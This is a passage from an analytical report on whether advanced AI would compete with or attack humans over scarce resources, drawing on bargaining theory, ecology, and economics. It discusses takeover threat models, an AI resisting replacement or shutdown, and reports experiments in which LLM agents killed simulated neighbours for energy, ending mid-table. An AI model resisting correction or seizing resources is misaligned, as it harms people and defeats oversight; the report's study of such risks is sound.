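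In the first numerical example, the taking condition held because taking the resource was worth 7 to the agent and the best trade was worth only 3. But the others stood to lose 100, so they should have been willing to offer the agent something worth 8. Ants can't make such an offer, but people often can. Anyone who predicts that an agent will attack people therefore has to explain why they wouldn't make the offer or why the agent would refuse it.

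A deal can still leave one side with almost nothing. If A would win with probability 0.99 and fighting would do it harm worth only 0.01 of the resource, A won't accept less than 0.98, and B gets at most 0.02. In Fearon's model, both sides have a reason to settle, but the terms depend on how badly each could hurt the other.

### Bluffing

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are too confident. Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance. A then wants at least 0.6 of the prize and B wants at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole.

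Rivals could try comparing what they know, but each has reasons to hide it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but as Fearon points out, it couldn't just announce how good its forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

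A side may also knowingly risk war to get better terms. Suppose A still wins with probability 0.7 but doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 0.1 or 0.25. A tough B, for which the cost is 0.1, will let A have up to 0.8. A fragile B will let it have up to 0.95. If A demands 0.8, it gets 0.8 for certain. If it demands 0.95, a fragile B gives in and a tough B fights, which leaves A with 0.6. When there is a 75% chance that B is fragile, the larger demand is worth

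0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.86,

so A makes it and accepts a one-in-four chance of war. B can insist that it is tough, but a fragile B would insist on the same thing.

Fighting is sometimes the only convincing way to show toughness. Fearon suggests that a small country or group, such as Finland or the Chechens, may fight a war it expects to lose in order to build a reputation that deters later attacks. Reputation is also Hobbes's third cause of quarrel.

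### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some things lose their value when people divide them. Two princes can't each have half a throne, and splitting one dose of an antidote between two people may save neither. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but doubts that it often does, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession on something else. If that fails, they can draw lots. Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting.

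A lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.7 would be worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, which is 0.1 more for each than war. Powell (2006) likewise argues, against Fearon, that even when a prize is indivisible, there are bargains both sides would prefer to war. But someone who loses a lottery for the antidote will die if he accepts the result, so he has strong reason to agree to the lottery and then fight if he loses.

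### Promises that nobody can enforce

If one side will later have both the power and a reason to break a deal, the other may prefer to fight now. This commitment problem can cause a war even between rivals who know exactly how strong each side is and want to avoid the losses from fighting.

Suppose a prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and whoever wins a war keeps it for both years. One side is in decline. It would win with probability 0.7 if it fought now, but only 0.1 next year. Fighting still costs each side 0.1, so for the declining side, fighting now is worth

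2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If the declining side waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year the other side will have a 90% chance of winning a war and won't accept less than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves at most 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, and the declining side attacks even if its rival offers it everything today.

War gives the rising side only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the rising side instead handed over everything this year and 0.4 next year, it would keep 0.6 and the declining side would get 1.4, so each would be 0.1 better off than after a war. But next year the rising side could get at least 0.8 by threatening war, and nobody could make it settle for 0.6.

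Waiting can be worth more to the declining side when its power falls more slowly. If its chance of winning fell to 0.3 instead of 0.1, it could get up to 0.4 next year, and waiting could be worth as much as 1.4. Powell also finds that large, rapid shifts in power lead these bargains to break down.

Fearon points out that the declining side may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to break that promise because Austria would have had to give way.

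A rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. This is harder when the disputed resource is itself a source of strength, as land, energy and factories often are, because even a small concession can be very dangerous if it makes the next one harder to refuse. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war.

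An advantage to striking first also creates a commitment problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first and 0.55 if B did, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value of the disputed resources by fighting. A would expect 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 from striking first, so it won't accept less than 0.75 in a peaceful division. B would expect 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 from striking first, so it won't let A have more than 0.65, and no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large, because Europe's great powers had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of acceptable bargains and makes other disagreements harder to settle.

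Guarding against surprise attacks also takes resources. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, includes "costs of peace" among the reasons why rational rivals might fight. If each side had to spend 0.15 of the prize on defences for the peace to hold, 0.7 would be left to share, while a war that ended the need for defences would leave 0.8.

### When the weaker side can't live on its share

Fearon's model doesn't include a subsistence level, the minimum a side needs to stay alive. Adding one is this report's own extension. Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.95 but lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the total resources by fighting. A won't accept a share below 0.85, so B gets at most 0.15 in a peaceful deal. If B needs 0.3 to live, it dies under any deal A would accept, whereas fighting gives it a 5% chance of winning enough to survive. B therefore has nothing to lose by fighting,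 and A can't deter it with threats. A can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike first.

B could survive without winning if it could make the war harmful enough to A. A would accept 0.7, leaving B the 0.3 it needs, if fighting did A harm worth at least 0.25. B might achieve this by preparing to destroy the prize rather than lose it, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. That works only if A believes the threat and can't disarm B first.

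The problem is much smaller if the resources at stake are far larger than what B needs. Suppose A wants the Sun's whole output and B needs only the tiny share that reaches the Earth. Even if A were certain to win, it would do better to leave B that share if it would lose more than that by fighting. Two groups that depend on one valley are in much more danger from each other, because neither could survive giving up much of it.

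### Whether being useful protects people

Trade can create something new, whereas the deals above only divide what already exists. An agent may therefore keep people alive because it gains more from working with them than from taking what they have.

Because of comparative advantage, people can be worth hiring even if the agent is better than they are at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty and is $200 better off. Betty has the comparative advantage because she gives up less than Alice does by preparing the return.

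But as with Yudkowsky's horses, the principle doesn't guarantee Betty a living. Suppose Alice gets fast enough to do her return in three minutes. That time is worth $50 to her, so she won't pay Betty more than that. Betty still has the comparative advantage if she has nothing better to do, but she can't live on $50 an hour if her rent and food cost $60 an hour. If Alice's fees also rose to $10,000 an hour, those three minutes would be worth $500 again. Similarly, human wages in a world of very capable AI would depend on whether the AI improved faster at its most valuable work or at the work it might hand to people.

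An AI's incentives to trade or fight would also depend on what it was short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live and their work frees more of its chips to look for primes. If it is short of energy, it has a strong incentive to seize the power supply and, as they put it, "let humans starve in the dark", because people use energy it needs.

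By a rough estimate, an agent short of energy could get far more of it from the land that feeds a person than from that person's physical work. A person eats about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day. Crops turn perhaps 1% of sunlight into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity, so panels on the land that feeds one person could supply almost 50 kilowatt-hours a day. A labourer does about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of physical work a day. The agent would gain energy by feeding him only if his skills saved it enough to make up the difference.

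Salib and Goldstein reply that a more powerful AI might solve its energy problem, for instance by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips instead. That is possible, but people would have to survive the period before the reactors were ready. Salib and Goldstein also concede that human labour might stop being worth anything to AI systems.

In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace disputes the common idea that advanced AI would have no more use for people than people have for ants. She says ants could do many useful jobs if we could hire them, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing other insects off crops and repairing things in places too small for our hands. They could also agree to stay out of our kitchens. We don't trade with them mainly because we can't talk to them, an obstacle that AI wouldn't face with people.

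Grace is right that someone much weaker can still be useful. Communication makes a bargain possible, but it doesn't give the weaker side a right to refuse. If the builder from the first section could talk to the ants in the field, he might pay them to clean his pipes and still want the field for his building. He might also force them to clean the pipes on his terms. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and they used that ability to give orders.

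### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want the law to give such rights to AI systems in order to keep humans safe. They have in mind AI that has goals people don't want, can plan strategically, and is moderately powerful, with some chance of escaping human control but a lot to lose in a fight. Today's law treats AI as property. If a company owns a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own, it will want to replace that system with one whose goals overlap 80%, and the courts and police will back the company. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and it may have to defeat everyone who would help switch it off.

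They represent this as a game in which each side can either leave the other alone or attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening an AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. The AI is in much the same position as B when B would not survive any peace.

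Salib and Goldstein argue that the obvious remedy, a right not to be deleted, would be fragile. Suppose the law makes people treat an obedient AI well enough that it gets 1,500 of the 5,000 and people keep 3,500. The AI would then prefer to obey, because fighting would give it only 1,000. But if the total were 3,999, no split would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer using it to leaving it alone. People could also abolish the right later, and the more they gave up to respect it, the more tempted they would be to do so.

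Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. They don't think a contract between the two sides never to attack each other would work, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. The contracts would instead cover ordinary deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. An attack would end this trade. In their model each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

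They acknowledge that the model ignores discounting, but say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discount is very small. Let δ be the weight of each deal compared with the one before. An endless series of deals is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If each side cared 0.1% less about each successive deal, or thought there was a 0.1% chance each time that trade would end, even an infinite number of deals would be worth only 3,000. The actual numbers could be more favorable than these, but the argument has to account for patience and trust from the start.

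Trade also doesn't remove the danger that one side will attack out of fear. Salib and Goldstein note that once trade is worth more than 5,000, peace is the best outcome for both sides, but each should still attack if it expects the other to. The further the value of trade rises above 5,000, the more strongly each side can suspect an attack and still do better by staying peaceful, as the table shows for their payoffs.

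| Value of continued trade to each side | Chance of an attack above which it is better to attack first |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here as well, because granting them would show AI systems that people intended to cooperate. They would withhold some other rights, such as a right for an AI to keep its abilities private, because people would then find it harder to judge how a conflict would go, as Russia did with Japan. They also think that giving an AI the right to copy or improve itself would make people less safe, because its power could then grow very quickly.

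*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an almost complete lack of formal models of conflict between people and AI, with *AI Rights for Human Safety* a notable exception. The evidence that trade promotes peace therefore comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of studies of trade and war found that about twice as many linked trade with peace as found the opposite.

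These results are encouraging, but the people involved could all hurt each other, and none of them could replace the other side with machines. Salib and Goldstein also mention a case in which people's usefulness didn't protect them. The Portuguese Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the property it confiscated to find more victims. This damaged Portugal's trade, because foreign merchants couldn't recover their loans once a debtor was in prison. The merchants were valuable to the country, but the people who could seize their property didn't bear most of the loss. Similarly, an AI that would lose little from the end of trade might attack even if the world as a whole would lose a great deal.

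The most serious objection to the proposal is that an AI could use its earnings to become strong enough not to need people. Salib and Goldstein accept that in that case the rights would have made things worse, since people might have won an earlier fight. But they think a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so delaying the fight is usually better. They also suggest that an AI should lose its legal rights if it uses its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. This threat could deter an AI that has property to lose, as long as people could still carry it out.

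If people expected to lose that ability, they would be like the declining side in Fearon's model, with a reason to attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. In the two-year example, trade worth 0.2 to the declining side would raise the value of waiting from 1.2 to as much as 1.4, more than the 1.3 it gets by fighting. But if the same trade strengthened the rival so much that the declining side's chance of winning next year fell from 0.1 to zero, the declining side could get only 0.1 of next year's prize. Waiting would then be worth at most 1.3, no more than it gets by fighting.

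## How competition can kill without an attack

One species can drive another extinct just by eating the same food. The two never have to fight or even notice each other. Much the same can happen between people in a market where everyone obeys the law, because a buyer who pays more for land or energy leaves less for anyone who can't match the price. People who lose their living this way may have nobody to threaten or bargain with.

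### Two species with one food supply

Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra competition equations to work out when two species can live side by side. Let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be their numbers. K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub> are their carrying capacities, the numbers that the habitat can support when the other species is absent, and r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are their growth rates when they have plenty of room. The numbers then change at the rates

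dx<sub>1</sub>/dt = r<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub>(1 − (x<sub>1</sub> + ax<sub>2</sub>)/K<sub>1</sub>)

dx<sub>2</sub>/dt = r<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>(1 − (x<sub>2</sub> + bx<sub>1</sub>)/K<sub>2</sub>).

Here a is how much each member of the second species holds back the first, compared with one more member of the first, and b is the same measure for the first species' effect on the second. If a is 0.5, two members of the second species use as much of what the first needs as one extra member of the first would.

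Suppose the carrying capacities are 1,000 and 800, a is 0.5 and b is 1.2. When the first species has filled the habitat, its 1,000 members use as much of the second's food as 1,200 members of the second would. The habitat can feed only 800, so the second species has more deaths than births. When the second species has filled the habitat instead, its 800 members use only as much of the first's food as 400 members of the first would, so the first can still grow. Whatever their starting numbers, the first species ends up at 1,000 and the second disappears. If the second could grow by 10% a year in an empty habitat, it shrinks by about 5% a year once the first is near its maximum, and halves every 14 years.

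If b drops to 0.6, the 1,000 members of the first species use only as much food as 600 of the second would. This leaves some food over, so both species persist. The table shows where their numbers settle for several values of b.

| Effect of each member of the first species on the second (b) | First species | Second species |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 857 | 286 |
| 0.75 | 960 | 80 |
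| 0.8 or more | 1,000 | 0 |

The weaker species' survival therefore depends on having enough food that the stronger one can't use or doesn't reach, not on the stronger one's kindness. But even if the equations predict that the weaker species survives, one hard winter could wipe out a population of 80.

More food wouldn't necessarily help either. If both carrying capacities doubled while b stayed at 1.2, the first species would grow to 2,000 and use as much food as 2,400 members of the second, but the habitat could feed only 1,600 of the second. The extra food would save the second species only if something stopped the first from multiplying and eating that food.

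The Moscow biologist Georgy Gause tested this in the early 1930s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. He grew two species in tubes and regularly fed them bacteria. Each did well by itself, but when he put them together, *P. aurelia* multiplied and *P. caudatum* died out. But *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed largely on yeast at the bottom of the tube while *P. caudatum* ate bacteria higher up.

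Ecologists call the general rule the competitive exclusion principle: two species that depend on the same limited resource can't both keep their numbers constant. Coexistence is easier in nature than in a test tube because conditions change and habitats vary, and dozens of kinds of plankton can share a lake with only a few nutrients. The ecologist David Tilman added a rule about which species wins: the one that can live on less of the resource, even if it is smaller and slower. If one alga can live on 2 micrograms of nitrate per litre and another needs 5, the first keeps growing until it has drawn the nitrate down to 2, and the second starves.

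Solar farms need the same sunlit land as wheat fields, so machines could compete with humans even though they don't eat wheat. An AI that lived among the asteroids, as Tipler expects, would compete less with humans, much as *P. bursaria* reduced competition by feeding at the bottom of the tube.

### What drives species extinct

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that about a million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction, many of them within decades. *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*, a 2026 research protocol, reports that people have significantly altered about 75% of the world's land, mainly for farms, towns and infrastructure.

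Most of this damage is a side effect. A farmer who ploughs a meadow usually wants to grow a crop and is indifferent to the voles that live there. *LIFE* (2025), a peer-reviewed study that maps how changes in land use affect extinctions, cites the IUCN Red List, the main international record of species' extinction risk, as showing that agriculture threatens 70% of vertebrate species on land and logging threatens 46%.

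People also kill many animals on purpose. *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change* ranks land-use change as the driver that most affects land and fresh water, but ranks direct exploitation, such as hunting and fishing, above climate change worldwide. At sea, IPBES ranked exploitation first, mostly because of fishing.

Even then, the people who do the killing seldom want the species gone. Hunters killed Steller's sea cow for its meat and wiped it out within about 27 years of its discovery in 1741, though they would have been better off if some had survived. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, was an exception. Farmers in Tasmania blamed it for killing their sheep, and between 1888 and 1909 the government paid bounties on more than 2,000 of them in a deliberate attempt to get rid of a competitor for the sheep.

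The two causes are hard to separate, because one often leads to the other. *Circling the drain* describes rainforests in Veracruz, Mexico, where clearing trees leaves large animals with too little habitat and also lets poachers into places they couldn't reach before. The poachers may never meet the people who cleared the trees.

This record is good evidence that an agent with a low w, the weight it gives to others' losses, can destroy a great many others while pursuing other goals. But people, unlike animals, can bargain, sue and vote.

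### The Beothuk of Newfoundland

Those abilities haven't always been enough. The Beothuk lived on the island of Newfoundland and moved with their food, catching seals, salmon and seabirds on the coast in spring and summer and hunting caribou inland in autumn. European crews had fished around the island in summer since the 1500s. In the 1700s, English settlers began to stay all year and took over salmon rivers and sealing places, and the Beothuk withdrew inland, where food was often short. They probably numbered a few hundred in the 1760s. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, told settlers that 72 had been alive in 1811. She died of tuberculosis in 1829.

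Most settlers wanted the fish and didn't need the Beothuk to die. Trade might have given the settlers a reason to want the Beothuk nearby, but it hardly developed, partly because the Beothuk could get iron for free by collecting nails and hooks from fishing stations that crews left empty each winter. The gain from trading, which is T in the taking condition, was close to zero for both sides.

But the motives were mixed, and some of the deaths were killings. Beothuk raiders took nets and boats, and settlers shot some of them in revenge. In 1819 an armed party looking for stolen property captured a woman named Demasduit and killed her husband when he tried to free her. Historians disagree about how many Beothuk died from violence, hunger and disease. The archaeologist Ralph Pastore, in *The Collapse of the Beothuk World* (1989), put most weight on their loss of the coast. If he was right, the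 Beothuk would have been in grave danger even without the violence.

In 1769 the colonial governor tried to protect the Beothuk by proclaiming that anyone who murdered one of them would face the death penalty. But the proclamation gave them no right to the salmon rivers, so even if everyone had obeyed it, the Beothuk would have been left without much of their food.

### When someone else can pay more

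Property rights usually provide that protection, but only to people who own something. Suppose 100 families each rent a hectare in a valley to grow their food, and could pay up to $2,000 a year in rent and still have enough to live on. A company offers the landowner $5,000 a hectare for solar panels to run its computers. The owner accepts, and the families have to leave, even though the company has paid for everything it uses.

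If the families can earn money elsewhere and buy food, they will probably be fine. But if companies make similar offers in every valley, less land grows food, and food prices rise. A family whose work a machine can do more cheaply may then be unable to buy enough to eat, even though the shops are open and nobody has stolen anything.

Trade was the peaceful alternative to taking in the earlier examples, but here it harms the families, because the landowner receives the money and they have no part in the deal. The company would make this deal even if it would never use force. If the families owned the valley, they could refuse the offer, or accept it and spend the $5,000 on food.

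People have starved before because food prices rose. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that this explains much of the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about two to three million people. By his figures, that year's rice supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice, while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Other researchers think the shortage was more serious than Sen believed, and the colonial government made things worse by confiscating boats and rice stocks near the coast. Markets weren't the only cause, but the labourers' main problem was that others could outbid them for rice.

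Data centres' demand for electricity is a very mild present-day example. In PJM, the electricity grid that serves all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., the price of guaranteeing enough supply at peak times rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year from June 2024 to about $329 for the year from June 2026. The grid's independent market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. Households pay part of it through their bills, although this charge is only one item on the bill. People own and run the companies buying the power, and higher bills are far less serious than starvation.

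### What happened to the horses

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, a lecture by the economist Anton Korinek (2019), describes how people and horses lived in symbiosis for centuries until tractors made horses useless on farms. Korinek quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that the role of humans in production would diminish in the same way.

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, though nobody had set out to eliminate them. Feeding them had taken up roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, and once tractors could pull ploughs, farmers had better uses for the land. They bred fewer foals and sold many of the older animals for slaughter. Yudkowsky pointed out that comparative advantage did not prevent this decline.

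The analogy has weaknesses. Unlike horses, which never owned land and whose owners decided how many would be born, people own land, vote, and choose whether to have children. There are also more than six million horses in the United States today, because many people enjoy riding them. An animal with almost no economic value can do well if those with money care about it, but its numbers then depend on their tastes.

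### A model of people and machines

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines as two populations in the same economy. Both supply labour and use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Each population grows if its members get more than their subsistence level and shrinks if they get less. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that human numbers tend to grow until food runs short.

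In the simplest version, people and machines do the same work and the supply of land is fixed. Output is

Y = T<sup>α</sup>(A<sub>h</sub>L<sub>h</sub> + A<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>,

where T is the amount of land (unrelated to the T in the taking condition), L<sub>h</sub> and L<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of people and machines, and A<sub>h</sub> and A<sub>m</sub> are how much work each of them does. In a competitive market, a share α of the output goes to whoever owns the land, as rent, and the rest goes to workers as wages.

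Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 units of land, that α is one half, and that each person and each machine needs one unit of output to keep going. A person does one unit of work and a machine does four. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, who get half their income from wages and half from rent. If machines are added, the result depends on who owns the land.

| Share of the land that people own | People | Machines | One person's wage |
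|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 133 | 67 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 93 | 218 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 22 | 361 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 0.125 |

When people own all the land, machines make them better off. The machines earn just enough to maintain themselves, and the land supports a third more people than before. When people own none of the land, each can earn only an eighth of what they need to survive, and they die out without any machine attacking them. In every row, a person living on wages alone would starve.

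Korinek also considers an economy with many goods, in which machines keep getting more productive. He finds that human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. Machines have no property rights, so that everything beyond their upkeep goes to people.
2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
3. Machines can't do without some product that only human labour can make.

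The second condition is the economic equivalent of *P. bursaria* and its yeast. The first condition is in tension with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property, because in Korinek's model, machines that own property gradually squeeze people out.

People could still have plenty to eat even if they were a tiny part of a huge economy. In the simple version of the model, suppose people own 10% of the land and can't lose it. If each machine did 40 units of work instead of four, rents would rise so much that their land could support 193 people, up from 22. So the danger is greatest if people's share of the land keeps shrinking.

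People's share of resources could shrink in several ways. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists two that respect property rights. Machines may be more productive than people, or more patient. If people sold 2% of their remaining land every year to pay for things they wanted now, they would have 13% of their original land left after a century. The paper also lists ways that don't respect property rights, including brute force and using superior intelligence to extract payments.

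Korinek thinks the process may already have begun. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a two-part account of his work, he regards companies such as Google and Facebook as the closest thing today to artificially intelligent agents. He points to the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. He also reclassified the American national accounts for that year, labeling consumption (68% of GDP) "human absorption" and investment (18%) "machine absorption".

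This relabelling proves very little. Investment includes bakery ovens, which make bread for people, and the server farms mostly served human users and shareholders. To show that an economy was starting to serve machines, one would have to find machines whose output went mainly to other machines and never came back to people as goods or income.

### Ownership, taxes and growing supply

Most of the reassuring answers rely on people owning the machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) examines when a technology that replaces workers can leave everyone better off. It identifies two main ways such a technology increases inequality: innovators earn large profits, and the prices of labour, land and other inputs change. A landowner whose rents rise can afford to compensate a worker whose wages fall, but someone has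 to require him to do so.

Ownership alone might protect only a few people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) point out that capital, such as hammers, has so far become less valuable when there weren't enough workers to use it, which limited how far the rich could pull ahead. Robots that can do the workers' jobs would remove that limit. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to keep increasing inequality, with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors eventually controlling the galaxies.

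In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht examines the claim that labour's share of income will go to zero. Wages can still rise as that share shrinks, because a small share of a huge economy can be a lot of money. Suppose wages fall from 60% of income to 1% while the economy grows 1,000-fold. Total wages then rise about 17-fold, and workers can buy far more of anything whose price stays the same. But if land also becomes 1,000 times as expensive, they can afford only about a sixtieth as much of it as before. Whether they prosper or go hungry depends on how much land it takes to feed them.

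Redistribution could fill the gap at modest expense. Giving eight billion people $1,000 a year each would take about 7% of today's world output, and only 0.7% if output grew tenfold. But if the price of food also rose tenfold, the same payment would buy only a tenth as much food, and maintaining its value would again take 7% of output. Korinek's policy options therefore include both a regular subsistence income and a "human reservation", in which people hold restricted property rights. One version might give each person land or energy that nobody could buy or sell. This would work however high prices rose, and would also stop people from gradually selling what they live on. His remaining option is to steer technological progress.

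Predictions like these have failed before because supply grew. Malthus expected hunger to limit the human population, but an American acre now yields about seven times as much maize as it did in the 1930s, and people in rich countries have fewer children than they could feed. Power stations and chip factories can multiply too, so Korinek locates the danger in resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land. But the supply of other resources still has to grow faster than demand, and software can copy itself much faster than people can have babies. If machines multiply as quickly as new power stations open, people are in the same position as the species whose habitat doubled in size while its competitor doubled in number.

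In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, asks why humans would keep control of such a world, or even survive in it, which he thinks the whole discussion takes for granted. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with all the capital. He also doubts that anyone would respect human property rights indefinitely. Whether those rights last depends less on economics than on who runs the courts and the police.

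### Whether the protections would last

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that these protections could decay without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. A government that neglected its workers and soldiers would soon be poor and in danger. If AI did the work and the fighting, and most tax came from companies that ran on AI, a government could neglect its citizens and lose very little.

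Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. People might increasingly get their news, companionship and ideas from AI systems, and some of those ideas might favour giving AI still more to do. Each change could speed up the others. A company that gained from automation could lobby for favourable laws, and AI-written media could make those laws popular. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process or secure the resources they need, so Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to human extinction.

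Savings and pensions look less secure on this view. Someone who loses her savings will probably get by if she can still find work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other means of support if the state stops enforcing her claim to them. Full automation could put nearly everyone in the second person's position.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts some of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees, for instance, that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. An idea that persuaded a whole country to stop farming would once have died out with its believers, but machines could keep the farms going while the idea spread.

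Davidson nevertheless thinks that the most convincing versions rely on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining too much power, and he worries far more about AI that actively seeks power. AI systems that faithfully serve their owners' interests would presumably invest their owners' money well and warn them that they were losing control. A reader's comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly expects power to pass to a small group of humans, or to more plainly misaligned AI, before everyone gradually loses it.

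This is a good objection to the idea that all of humanity would drift into ruin by accident, but it is less comforting for people outside the small group. If a few thousand owners control the land and the machines, everyone else depends on the owners' wishes, just as they would depend on an AI's. Honest AI advisers also can't make rivals cooperate. Every company's adviser might correctly warn that automating everything will harm people in the long run, but also that any company that holds back will go bankrupt before then.

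A group can lose influence without losing its livelihood. English landowners dominated the country before the Industrial Revolution and mostly missed out on the fortunes it created, yet many of their descendants live more comfortably than they did. British monarchs lost nearly all their power and kept their palaces, though one was executed along the way. But the people who took over from the landowners and monarchs also needed food and land, which gave them a strong reason to keep farming going that machines might not have.

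In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out how people would respond. He points out that the feedback loops in these scenarios run only one way, with each loss of influence causing the next. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is unlike most of history. People form movements, change their minds and vote governments out, and countries adopt technologies at different speeds.

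The history of the Scottish Highlands gives some support to this. From the late 1700s, landlords there evicted thousands of tenants because sheep farmers would pay higher rents. In the 1880s the remaining tenants, though outvoted and much poorer than their landlords, went on rent strike and occupied land, which led Parliament to give them secure tenure in 1886. But the law came about a century after the evictions began, and most of the evicted families never returned. The landlords also couldn't replace the police and soldiers with machines.

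Resistance has dangers too. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a sound bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect machines to overtake them, whether or not the machines ever do. A population that expected to lose its land and influence would be in the position of Fearon's declining side, and its gradual displacement could then end in a war.

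## What AI agents have done when resources ran short

Researchers can put today's language models into small simulated worlds where agents die if they run out of food or power, and count how often the agents share, steal and kill. A program describes the situation to the model in text, the model replies with an action, and the program computes the result. Nobody can observe how a superintelligence would treat people who needed the same land or energy, but these experiments give some idea of w, the weight an agent gives to others' losses, and of whether agents behave worse when resources are scarce.

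### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes the simplest of these tests. Two agents started side by side on a grid with no food, each with 20 units of energy. Standing still used one unit per turn and moving used two. An agent could give energy to its neighbour, or kill it and take whatever energy it had left. The instructions explained these rules but set no goal, not even staying alive.

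This design removes most of the protections in the taking condition. Trade can't produce any more energy, so T is zero, and there is no outsider to punish an attack. Only w and the chance that the neighbour strikes first can still deter an agent from attacking. The table shows how often agents from six of the eight models attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (not told it was a game) |
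|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
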